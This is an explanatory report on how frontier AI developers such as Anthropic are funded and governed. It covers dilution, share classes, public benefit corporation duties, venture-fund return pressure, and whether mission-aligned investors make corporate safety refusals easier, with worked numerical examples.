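# Mission-aligned investors as a counterweight to venture-capital return pressure at frontier AI developers

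## Who pays for a frontier AI developer, and what rights do they get?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training costs far more than these companies earn in their early years, so they need outside money, and the people who supply it usually want a profit. Seeking profit can conflict with safety. A developer may have to choose between a military contract and its own limits on how soldiers use its models, or between releasing a model on schedule and holding it back. Some people in AI safety and philanthropy hope that a company's leaders will find it easier to give up income if part of the money comes from investors who care more about safety than returns and don't manage other people's savings.

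Judging that argument requires knowing how these companies raise money and what they give investors in return. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it had to publish the details of its ownership before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### Funding rounds and dilution

A young company raises money in funding rounds, in which it creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. The price per share multiplied by the number of shares after the sale is the company's post-money valuation. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation, which is the value the investors placed on the company before their investment. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so the investors valued the existing company at $900 billion and received about 6.7% of the enlarged one. Such a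 valuation is based on the price a few buyers agreed to pay for a small share of the company, so the whole company might not sell for that much.

When a company sells new shares, existing shareholders who don't buy any own a smaller percentage of the company. This is called dilution. Suppose an investor owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares and buys no more, while the company sells a fifth of itself in each of three rounds.

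| | New money | Post-money valuation | Total shares | Investor's stake | Value of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | – | 100 million | 10% | – |
| Round 1 | $20 million | $100 million | 125 million | 8% | $8 million |
| Round 2 | $100 million | $500 million | 156 million | 6.4% | $32 million |
| Round 3 | $400 million | $2 billion | 195 million | 5.1% | $102 million |

The stake falls by almost half between the first round and the third, while its value grows about thirteenfold. Dilution in a successful company therefore reduces an early investor's influence but not their wealth. The investor would have had to buy a tenth of every round to stay at 10%, paying $2 million, then $10 million, then $40 million.

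Maintaining a percentage stake in a frontier developer quickly becomes expensive. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, compiled by Reuters in October 2026, lists four rounds from March 2025 onward: $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, $13 billion at $183 billion, $30 billion at $380 billion, and the $65 billion round. If all four valuations are post-money, an investor who held 10% before these rounds and bought no more shares would have ended with about 7.5%, before counting any shares that Anthropic issued to staff. Staying at 10% would have cost about $11 billion.

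A company's capitalization table, or cap table, lists its owners and their stakes. In March 2026, Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, put the number of Anthropic's holders besides the largest at roughly 270. Some of the investors she interviewed had bought in through special-purpose vehicles, which pool several people's money to buy one block of shares, so a single entry on the table can represent many people.

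### Profits, votes and board seats

An investor may hold a claim on profits, a vote, and a board seat. These often come together, but a company can sell them separately.

The claim on profits entitles a shareholder to dividends, if the company pays any, and to part of the price if someone buys the company. In a young company, it mostly means the chance to resell the shares at a profit. The Delaware Code, the law under which Anthropic and many other American companies incorporate, gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders vote to elect directors and to approve mergers and changes to the charter. They do not ordinarily vote on customers or products, so their votes affect a decision such as whether to take a defense contract mainly through the choice of directors.

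The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest commitments. An investor who leads a funding round can often negotiate the right to name a director. According to KSL, the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round at Anthropic in May 2023 and gained board representation through its partner Yasmin Razavi. A director owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, even when one investor picked her. Some investors instead get an observer, who cannot vote but attends meetings and reads the board papers, so the investor can hear of a decision early and argue about it.

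Non-voting shares carry a claim on profits but no ordinary vote. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* allows a company to issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the ordinary vote through a single share with no claim on profits. Non-voting holders still have some protection, because Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would damage that class's rights. Anthropic's non-voting shares also generally convert into voting ones when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

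A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and Anthropic uses it. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. In a conventional Delaware company, directors may consider other people's interests only as far as this benefits shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Delaware ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors, issued in July 2026. A company short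 of capital had accepted a financing that would raise its investors' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. The judge dismissed the claims and held that directors who sell control of a public benefit corporation cannot aim only for the best price for shareholders.

A board of this kind may lawfully turn money down, but the statute gives it little reason to. The law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, whether it favors profit or the mission, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public who stand to benefit from the mission cannot sue to enforce the balance. Shareholders can, if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 2% came to about $19 billion. Since the listing, $2 million has been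 enough, so quite small shareholders can now sue, though they may not win.

### Whose money it is

A company owes its ordinary shareholders no repayment, unlike its lenders, so a shareholder who wants out generally has to find a buyer. The demand for money back comes from whoever supplied the investor's funds, and it varies considerably between kinds of investor.

Venture capital funds are the most numerous investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, cites a count of more than 400 venture investors in Anthropic, none with more than 5%. A venture fund pools other people's money, usually for about ten years, to buy stakes in young companies in the hope of a few very large gains. The outside backers, such as pension funds and endowments, are called limited partners, and the firm that manages the fund is the general partner. Limited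 partners usually cannot withdraw early, but they expect their money back with a profit by the end of the fund's life, and the general partner must persuade them to back its next fund. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* mentions endowments and foundations among the limited partners of the venture funds in Anthropic, so a charity can own part of a frontier developer through a fund while the general partner makes every decision about the stake.

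A strategic investor is a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that invests partly to sell computing power or gain access to technology. The money ultimately belongs to the company's own shareholders, who cannot ask for it back but can sell their shares or press the management. By Lichtenberg's figures, Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion alongside the listing. Anthropic has committed to spend much more with them, at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners,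 and competitors." These roles give an investor plenty of influence without a vote. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its holding to 23.6%, but the terms allow conversion only while its stake stays at or below 12%.

Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's savings. GIC, Singapore's fund, was a lead investor in Anthropic's $30 billion round. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reported that GIC would keep its holding after Anthropic's listing. GIC has no limited partners waiting for a fund to wind up, but Singapore's government can call on the money and has its own interests in AI.

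No one can demand money back from a person who invests their own fortune, except that person's lenders. Wealthy individuals were prominent among Anthropic's early investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large round, of $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; James McClave; and a nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The round was about 0.1% of what Anthropic raised in the four rounds from March 2025 to May 2026, though each early dollar bought far more of the company.

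Foundations invest endowments that donors have given for charitable purposes. Neither the donor nor any client can withdraw the money, but the trustees must look after it and usually need it to earn something, since it pays for future grants. In 2024 the Ford Foundation bought $5 million of Anthropic shares, the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought $1 million, and Omidyar Network, through which Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and his wife make philanthropic investments, bought $1.5 million. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that the three bought existing shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, so the $7.5 million went to FTX's estate and not to Anthropic. The buyers obtained no side agreement binding the company to a social purpose.

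Employees earn their stake through work. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price ($2.91 on average), and over 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the listing price of $83, these were worth nearly $250 billion, well above the $161 billion value of Amazon's stake. Unlike a fund, employees have no backers to answer to and can threaten to resign, but they have as much reason as any fund to want a high share price. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding.

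### The mission-aligned investor

A mission-aligned investor is one who would accept a lower return so that the company keeps to a stated public purpose, which in this field mainly means AI safety. That willingness is hard to observe while the shares are multiplying in value. Stated intentions vary even among investors who buy together. Roy Swan, who runs the Ford Foundation's mission investments, told ImpactAlpha, "We're only in this to serve our mission." Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network had offered Anthropic an investor who would be there for the returns as well as the impact. An investor who wants both might accept a lower return, but has not committed to doing so.

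Discussions of friendly capital easily confuse having no outside backers with caring about the mission. An investor without backers is free to accept a loss but may not want to. Amazon, for example, has no limited partners but has large commercial reasons to want Anthropic to grow, and a billionaire may simply want to make more money.

Knowing that someone runs an investment firm isn't enough to safely infer his priorities as an investor. After Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms for using Claude in early 2026, Mathews interviewed six of the company's investors, several of whom run investment firms. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic and said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had done the right thing even if it didn't help. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its stance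 on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but warned that America's adversaries were pursuing those capabilities with far fewer constraints. Six interviews are too few to show how common each view is.

Who funds a developer, and with what rights, matters for safety only if it changes what the developer does when money is at stake. A refusal here means a developer's decision to give up income for safety or ethical reasons, by declining a customer, a use or a release. Founders, employees, legal duties, competitors and governments all influence such decisions, so a company with mission-aligned shareholders may refuse for reasons unrelated to them. The question is therefore whether these investors make refusals more likely than they would have been if ordinary investors had held the same shares.

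## How does a venture fund's need for returns become pressure on a company?

A venture fund's limited partners expect a profit, and the general partner has to make it from the sale of a few companies. One fund's accounts show how large those companies must become and why a general partner may prefer a risky bet to a good, safe result.

### What a $500 million fund needs

Suppose limited partners commit $500 million and the general partner has led them to expect three times their money, or $1.5 billion. Managers typically keep 20% of a fund's profit, a share known as carried interest. If the fund sells its holdings for G million dollars in total, its profit is G − 500, and the limited partners receive

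G − 0.2 × (G − 500) = 0.8G + 100.

Setting this equal to 1,500 gives G = 1,750, so the fund needs gross proceeds of $1.75 billion, of which the manager keeps $250 million. Managers also usually charge a yearly fee of about 2% of the committed money. Over ten years that comes to $100 million and leaves $400 million to invest, so the investments have to return almost 4.4 times what the fund paid for them.

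Most venture investments fall far short of that. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites data from one large backer of venture funds, in which about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned roughly twenty times its cost, and the most successful funds had more loss-making investments than the others. A manager therefore has to plan for one company to bring in most of the proceeds. If the fund owns 10% of that company at the end and everything else fails, the company must be worth $17.5 billion. A sale at $2 billion would make the founders very rich but bring the fund only $200 million, less than half of what its backers put in.

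Now suppose the company can choose between a cautious plan and an aggressive one, and that the fund's other holdings will bring in $200 million either way.

| | Cautious plan | Aggressive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Company's final value | $3 billion for certain | 15% chance of $17.5 billion, otherwise nothing |
| Company's average value | $3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Fund's gross proceeds | $500 million | $1.95 billion or $200 million |
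| Limited partners' average receipts | $500 million | $419 million |
| Manager's average profit share | Nothing | $43.5 million |

The aggressive plan is worse on average for the company and the limited partners, but better for the manager, who shares in profits and not losses. These numbers are chosen to make the conflict stark. In practice, a manager who lost backers' money would struggle to raise more, and the aggressive plan is often worth more on average. Even when it is, the founder may prefer the cautious plan, because most of the founder's wealth is in this one company, while the fund has invested in others.

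A developer that delays a model for safety reasons usually gives up some chance of very fast growth to lower the chance of serious harm. A venture fund gains little from that trade, because it can lose no more than its stake and other people bear any further damage the model does.

The pressure also depends on what the investor paid. A fund that bought into Anthropic at a $5 billion valuation in 2023 had multiplied its money many times, at least on paper, by the time the valuation reached $965 billion. An investor who bought in at $965 billion and wants to triple its money needs the company to be worth about $2.9 trillion, or more if its stake is diluted. Each round brings in shareholders who haven't made a profit yet, so the need for growth continues after the early funds have met their targets.

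### Paper gains and the next fund

A general partner also has to consider its next fund. Pollman (2019) points out in *Startup Governance* that a fund's returns affect its manager's reputation, and therefore the manager's future income. The yearly fee alone is a strong incentive. At 2%, a $500 million fund pays its manager $10 million a year and a $2 billion fund pays $40 million, whether or not the fund makes a profit.

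A manager often has to raise money for the next fund before the current fund has sold much, so it relies on the estimated value of its holdings to show results. That value rises when a company sells new shares at a higher price. If a fund paid $50 million for 10% of a company, and a later round values the company at $5 billion and dilutes the fund to 8%, the manager can report a stake worth $400 million without having received any cash. Managers have some freedom in these estimates. They can leave weak investments at their old value while marking up the strong ones, which overstates returns, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter, quoted by 鲍 in *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元、超过45年科技IPO首日估值总和，VC“分散投资”逻辑正在失效*.

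This gives the manager a reason to care about a company's growth over the next year as well as its value at the end of the decade. A refusal that slows sales just before a funding round could hurt the manager's fundraising even if it had no lasting effect on the company.

Few managers can rely on past results instead. 董 reports in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”* that Aram Verdiyan, whose firm Accolade Partners invests in venture funds, counted only 20 of 3,000 US venture firms that had repeatedly tripled their backers' money over two decades. The average fund of the past ten years returned between one and two times the money invested in it. 鲍 reports that new money for venture funds has shrunk overall since 2021, and that three firms took nearly a third of what American funds raised in the first half of 2026.

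But the same incentive can also reduce a fund manager's influence over a company, because a manager who badly needs a developer's name in the portfolio is not well placed to dictate its behavior. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told the New York Times, in a story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), that few large funds want to say "We missed both" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

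### The levers

Investors who want to change a company's course have four main ways to do it. Pollman's article, which draws on earlier studies of young companies and a series of corporate scandals, describes how these options arise from the bargaining at each funding round.

Investors exert pressure most directly through board votes. In one sample that Pollman cites, founders held 34% of board seats after the first round of venture funding and 21% after the next. Outside directors' share rose from 59% to 72%, and most of them were investors by then. Investors with a majority can replace the chief executive, and a chief executive who knows this may do what the investors want without being threatened.

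Veto rights let an investor block particular transactions, such as selling the company below a set price or listing it on a stock exchange. They are less useful for forcing the company into a deal. An investor with a veto over a sale of the company cannot use it to make the company sign a defense contract, for example, but can agree to the sale in exchange for something else.

Contract terms can reward growth or penalize a lack of it without anyone voting. Most venture investors buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything in a sale. Some negotiate further protection. When the payments company Square sold $150 million of preferred shares at $15.46 each, the buyers secured at least $18.56 a share if Square went public. Square listed at $9, so each preferred share had to convert into about two ordinary shares to make up the difference,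 at the expense of founders and staff. Terms like these make a disappointing listing expensive for the people who run the company.

*Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation* (Albergotti, 2024) reports, citing people familiar with the deal, that a different kind of clause entitled some early Anthropic investors to extra shares if the company's valuation passed certain thresholds. This was partly why Anthropic sought a valuation of only $15 billion to $20 billion in its next round. The investors' terms changed a financial decision in an unexpected direction, but nothing suggests that they changed what Anthropic built or sold. Outsiders often can't trace such effects, because shareholder agreements can stay private, unlike a company's charter. *Stealth Governance* (2022) examines these agreements, in which venture-backed companies set rules for themselves.

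An investor can also refuse to join the next funding round. Venture investors generally supply enough money for twelve to twenty-four months, then decide whether to invest more. The lost money may matter less than the impression the refusal leaves on other investors, who assume that an existing shareholder knows the company well. A refusal therefore puts the most pressure on a company that is short of cash and has few other offers, and much less on one in which several hundred investors are trying to invest.

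### Founders with more control, but not less pressure

Over the past two decades investors have given up much of their formal power. Broughman and Wansley report that the share of boards that investors controlled after the first main venture round fell from 37.3% in 2002 to 10.1% in 2017. The average stake sold in that round fell from 46% to 30% between 2002 and 2019. Investors also replace founders less often. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives had gone within forty months. Among companies first funded between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had gone within four years.

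One explanation is that investors have so much money to invest that they compete to fund promising companies, which lets founders insist on keeping control. Broughman and Wansley think this is true but incomplete. They propose that investors and founders have an unspoken bargain, in which founders pursue riskier growth and investors offer job security, early chances to sell some shares, and a soft landing if the company fails.

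A hypothetical company that needs $20 million shows how this pressure can arise. Under a cautious plan, the company is equally likely to end up worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, for an average of $33 million. Under a risky plan, it ends up worth nothing in two of four equally likely cases and $50 million or $150 million in the others, for an average of $50 million. A founder who holds the same ordinary shares as the investor prefers the cautious plan, because a fairly sure payment is worth more to someone with no other wealth. If the investor switches to preferred shares, it takes the first $20 million of any sale. Both plans then leave nothing to divide in two of the four cases. In the other two, the cautious plan leaves $5 million or $55 million, while the risky plan leaves $30 million or $130 million. The founder no longer has a financial reason to be cautious,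 even though the investor hasn't ordered the founder to take more risk.

A founder who firmly controls the board may still run the company much as a venture investor would like. This matters for frontier AI developers because people often cite founders' voting power as evidence that these companies are independent.

It is less clear how far this account applies to frontier AI developers. Broughman and Wansley support it with a theoretical model and examples such as Uber and WeWork, but do not measure how much extra risk investors caused. They acknowledge that different numbers in the model could give different results. The effect of preferred shares also fades as a company grows. Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion by September 2026. Even if every dollar carried a right to repayment, the company's value would have had to fall by more than four-fifths from $965 billion before that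 right left ordinary shareholders with nothing. Founders who left another company over safety may also not want the bargain.

Pollman argues that even investors with board seats and vetoes may fail to use them, because investors who joined in different rounds want different things. One whose fund is near its end wants to sell, while another who has just bought in wants several more years of growth. Each round adds to these disagreements, which Pollman considers part of why boards missed misconduct at companies such as Uber and Theranos. Such divisions make it hard for investors to restrain a reckless founder, and presumably also to overrule a cautious one.

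### How much influence have Anthropic's investors sought?

The manager in the fund example above owned a tenth of the winner, but Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq each hold only 1% to 2% of Anthropic, as Drecksler (2026) notes. By contrast, Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when the company went public, and three venture investors sat on Facebook's board. Benchmark owned 11% of Uber and also had a board seat.

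Anthropic has roughly 300 investors, and *The investors with a new way to win in Silicon Valley*, a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report syndicated in The Currency, describes Spark Capital's Yasmin Razavi as the only outside investor on its board. She told Forbes that Spark's contribution to Anthropic's May 2023 round was the largest check in the firm's history. The $450 million round bought about 9% of a company then worth $5 billion, so Spark's own stake was smaller than Accel's in Facebook. Razavi can question management and hear of decisions early, but she has only one vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.

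Some firms that specialize in late funding rounds have a policy of not taking board seats. Broughman and Wansley give the example of DST, an early investor in Facebook. A firm like this chooses a company it already likes and waits. A fund that needed $1.75 billion and owned 1% of Anthropic would have reached that amount at a valuation of $175 billion. Anthropic passed that valuation in 2025, so the fund would have had no obvious need to interfere.

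Anthropic also seems to have had the stronger bargaining position. Sound Ventures, which had already backed OpenAI, asked the chief executives of both companies for permission before investing in Anthropic. Menlo led Anthropic's round at a valuation of about $18 billion. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026) recounts a podcast in which Menlo partner Matt Murphy said that, to do so, the firm raised more than $500 million for a special fund from backers such as state pension funds, while Anthropic forbade it to show them any financial forecasts. For a month or more, Murphy feared that the effort would fail. A shareholder who accepts such terms is unlikely to be telling the company what to do. Weinberg's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reported that the chief executive's leadership style frustrates some investors, which suggests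 that they don't always get what they want.

All this is good evidence that most of Anthropic's investors have little formal power, but weaker evidence that they have no influence, because a cap table doesn't record informal contact such as a phone call to a founder. Investors also had more power over the company when it was young. More than 20 firms turned down its early pitch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and people close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, supplied the first money instead.

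### Have the leading developers escaped their investors?

A 2024 forum post, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, raises the possibility that leading developers have largely freed themselves from investors' influence. According to the post, companies that chase profit tend to survive and attract capital, but only on average and over long periods. The post notes that in the short term investors regularly fail to stop companies from making terrible decisions, as at FTX. An investor might therefore shape the industry over a decade without being able to decide whether a developer trains a particular dangerous model.

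The post is a research proposal and doesn't try to settle the matter. In the most useful reply, a commenter argues for looking at informal power. The commenter writes that Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI during the 2023 leadership crisis, but it could threaten to hire OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI had to think about future funding. Other investors would also judge from OpenAI's behavior what their own money might get them.

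The reply is correct that the argument has a gap, because a developer that is free of its current shareholders can still depend on future investors.

### What investors say, what the next round requires, what competitors do

Pressure from current investors is the easiest kind to see. They can object in meetings, vote through a director who represents them, or complain to the press. A mission-aligned shareholder can help by supporting the company when it refuses their demands, or by holding a board seat or block of shares that a more demanding investor would otherwise have.

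The need to raise more money puts pressure on a company even if its current shareholders say nothing. Suppose a developer has a billion shares worth $200 each and needs $20 billion. It sells 100 million new shares, and the buyers end up with 9.1% of the company. If it first holds back a model, and slower growth cuts the share price to $140, it has to sell about 143 million shares, and the buyers get 12.5%. If a mission-aligned investor provides $1 billion of the money at $200 a share, the new investors' combined stake falls only to 12.3%. To avoid the extra dilution entirely, the company would have to raise all $20 billion from investors willing to pay the old price. Mission-aligned investors can therefore ease this pressure in proportion to how much they invest, and perhaps a little more if their participation reassures others.

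Frontier developers are unusually exposed to this pressure because they need so much capital. OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion by September 2026, compared with $2.4 billion for Facebook and about $20 billion for Uber before they went public. *Norms fading, investors make bets on AI rivalry* (Torrence and Mascarenhas, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have increasingly turned to the same pool of investors. Anthropic may be becoming less dependent on them, since its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. A company in that position could survive a failed funding round, but might not be able to expand as fast as its competitors.

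An AI developer that turns down a contract faces pressure from competitors that its own shareholders cannot remove. On a podcast described by 董, David George of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that too much money used to damage young software companies, which hired too many people and lost focus. An AI developer can spend extra money on computing power, which directly improves its product. If a competitor accepts the contract, it gets the income and can buy more computing power. At least 95 investors own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI and may recover through one company part of what they lose through the other, but the company that refused the contract still has less to spend.

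## Why might an investor with no outside backers make refusals easier?

A mission-aligned investor cannot remove the pressure from competitors, but might make a refusal cheaper for founders who are already inclined to make one.

### The argument in its strongest form

Suppose a developer turns down a large military contract and its share price stays flat for three years. A venture fund that has to triple its money in ten years needs the price to rise by about 12% a year. After three flat years, the fund needs a rise of about 17% a year for the remaining seven. An investor using her own fortune has no such deadline and can wait thirteen years for her money to triple. She also doesn't have to explain a lower valuation or a failed company to backers, or raise another fund from them.

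An investor with no outside backers needs only her own money to be free to accept a refusal. If she also cares about safety, she can help bring one about. She can buy new shares at the old price when other investors want a discount, which also takes only money. She can argue for the refusal while the founders are undecided, which takes access to them but no vote. The foundations with small stakes in Anthropic hope for this kind of influence. She needs votes, a board seat or a contract to prevent the dismissal of a chief executive who refused, or a later decision to drop the restriction.

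An investor with no outside backers also takes a place that a return-seeking investor would have had. Jaan Tallinn has made a similar argument about his own investments. She can replace a shareholder who would have complained just by investing, but to replace a hostile vote, she needs shares or a board seat that carries a vote. Only one outside investor sits on Anthropic's board, so a mission-aligned buyer could have replaced almost any of the others without changing who votes there.

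The argument is most persuasive when nobody has to use these powers. Founders know who owns their company when they decide whether to sign a contract. If they expect shareholders to be patient and the next funding round to be fairly priced, they may refuse without any dispute. This is plausible but very hard to check, because a company whose investors made no difference would look much the same from outside.

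The relevant measure is additionality, the difference an investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. Economists have studied it mostly through models of polluting companies, in which a company chooses between a dirty technology that harms outsiders and a clean one that earns less. A refusal involves roughly the same choice, except that the company gives up income instead of paying to clean up.

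### Would shareholders vote to give up money?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good causes to their owners and governments. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this for corporate charity, since shareholders can give away their own dividends. They reject it where the company can avoid a harm more cheaply than its owners can repair it. In their example, shareholders worried about mass shootings may achieve more by having Walmart stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than by donating the profits from those sales to gun control. Holding back a dangerous AI model fits this pattern, because a donation to safety research cannot undo misuse that has already happened.

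In Hart and Zingales's model, each shareholder gives harm to outsiders a weight between 0 and 1, but only when she feels responsible for the decision. Suppose a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage. A shareholder with weight w votes for the clean option if 100 is more than 150 − 60w, which means w is greater than five-sixths. The median shareholder's preference decides the vote. Hart and Zingales observe in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders do sometimes push companies toward actions that may reduce market value.

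Selling the company works differently from voting. If a company is worth $100 run cleanly and $150 run dirty, a buyer who cares only about money can offer $120 for the clean company and profit by running it dirty. Each small shareholder sells, because her own decision hardly affects the outcome. A buyer who wanted to clean up the dirty company would have to pay $150 for it and would end up with one worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result an "amoral drift", though they add that changes in American takeover law have weakened it. Nobody can launch a hostile bid for a private AI developer, but similar arithmetic applies when a mission-aligned investor sells her stake, because a buyer who expects the company to drop its restrictions can pay more than one who wants to keep them.

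The same two economists reached a more hopeful result about voting with Eleonora Broccardo. In the 2017 model, a shareholder with 1% of the company felt responsible for 1% of the harm, so the size of her stake made no difference to her vote. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, dropped that assumption. Here a shareholder counts the whole harm, h, at weight w, but bears only her own fraction, s, of the cost, c. She votes for the clean option if

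w × [h − (1 − s) × c] > s × c.

For a sole owner, s is 1 and the condition becomes wh > c, so she has to care quite a lot. For a tiny shareholder, s is close to zero, and any positive weight is enough if the harm exceeds the cost. If most shareholders are small, hold many different stocks and care even slightly, a binding vote produces the best outcome for society.

The three economists illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have incinerated a toxic substance for about $19 million. Instead, it released the substance into the Ohio River, at an estimated cost to society of $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have favored it only if they weighted other people's losses at more than about 1% of their own. Incineration would have cost an investor with a diversified portfolio of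 $500,000 about 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and the economists have no evidence that the Bronfmans took part in the decision.

A sympathetic billionaire may not make refusals easier if most of their fortune is in one AI developer, because they, like the Bronfmans, would have a lot of money to lose. The developer's founders and many of its employees are in the same position. The members of a large pension fund each have only a few dollars or cents at stake, so supporting a refusal would cost them almost nothing if they were given a vote.

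The result assumes that shareholders get a binding vote on the decision itself, which they ordinarily don't in a Delaware company. In a summary of an earlier version of *Exit vs. Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020) concede that shareholders may be unable to engage with a company that is private or where one person holds most of the votes. Anthropic was private until November 2026, and its founders now control just over half the ordinary vote.

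The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is. People disagree about whether a given military use of AI does harm at all, and some of Anthropic's investors thought the company was wrong to object. Even shareholders who care about society could therefore vote against a refusal. How much harm a refusal prevents also depends on competitors. Hart and Zingales consider a company whose only rival uses the dirty technology. If the company goes clean, it may lose the market to the rival, which then does the damage instead. Hart and Zingales leave open what the company's shareholders should do.

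### What can money do without votes?

An investor without votes can still buy or sell shares. In theory, this affects the company through its share price, which determines how large a stake it must sell to raise a given sum.

Broccardo and colleagues show that when conscientious investors sell their shares, the effect is weak because the lower price attracts buyers who don't care. If 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies clean up. In their model, nobody sells unless the most conscientious investors are willing to pay most of the clean-up cost themselves. They find selling more effective than voting only where most investors are purely selfish, since a selfish majority would vote against cleaning up.

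Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how much divestment raises the avoided companies' cost of capital, the yearly return they must offer investors. The effect depends on the share of wealth that socially conscious investors control, the fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely the returns of avoided companies follow those of the rest. In the United States, these investors control less than 2% of wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The returns move so closely together that ordinary investors need little inducement to swap one group of shares for the other. The estimated increase is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, which would come to about $880,000 a year for a company that had raised $20 billion. Socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a substantial effect. Berk and van Binsbergen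 also found little effect on share prices when companies entered or left a well-known index of responsible firms.

Their estimate concerns large portfolios of listed shares, but a stake in a private AI developer is harder to replace with something similar. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review finding that selling has little lasting effect on listed shares but can affect the cost of capital for other kinds of asset. The effect is probably largest for a young developer with few other offers of funding.

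The calculation matters most for an investor who buys existing shares, as the foundations did with Anthropic stock from FTX's estate. Such a purchase can make a refusal easier only through a tiny effect on the share price or through any votes and access that come with the shares. Berk and van Binsbergen see more promise in using votes, or in giving new money directly to projects that would otherwise lose too much for anyone to fund.

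### The price of a restriction

In a simple example, a project costs 100 and its founders have no money of their own. Ordinary investors consider the project worth 120, but only 90 if the developer keeps a safety restriction, such as a ban on some profitable use.

Without the restriction, ordinary investors pay 100 for shares worth 100, and the founders keep shares worth 20. With the restriction, the whole project is worth 90, so investors who want to break even won't supply the 100 it needs. A mission-aligned investor can make the restricted project fundable by giving up 10. She might pay 40 for shares worth 30, while ordinary investors pay 60 for shares worth 60.

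That leaves the founders with nothing instead of 20. They might accept if the restriction matters enough to them. If they care only about money, they will choose the unrestricted version unless the investor also pays them the 20 they would lose. Her sacrifice then rises to 30, the whole difference between the two versions.

| | No restriction | Restriction, founders accept the loss | Restriction, founders care only about money |
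|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Ordinary investors pay | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Value of their shares | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mission-aligned investor pays | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Value of her shares | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Value of founders' shares | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Mission-aligned investor's loss | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Most founders are probably somewhere in between. If they would give up 12 for the restriction, the investor has to compensate them for the other 8 and loses 18 in total.

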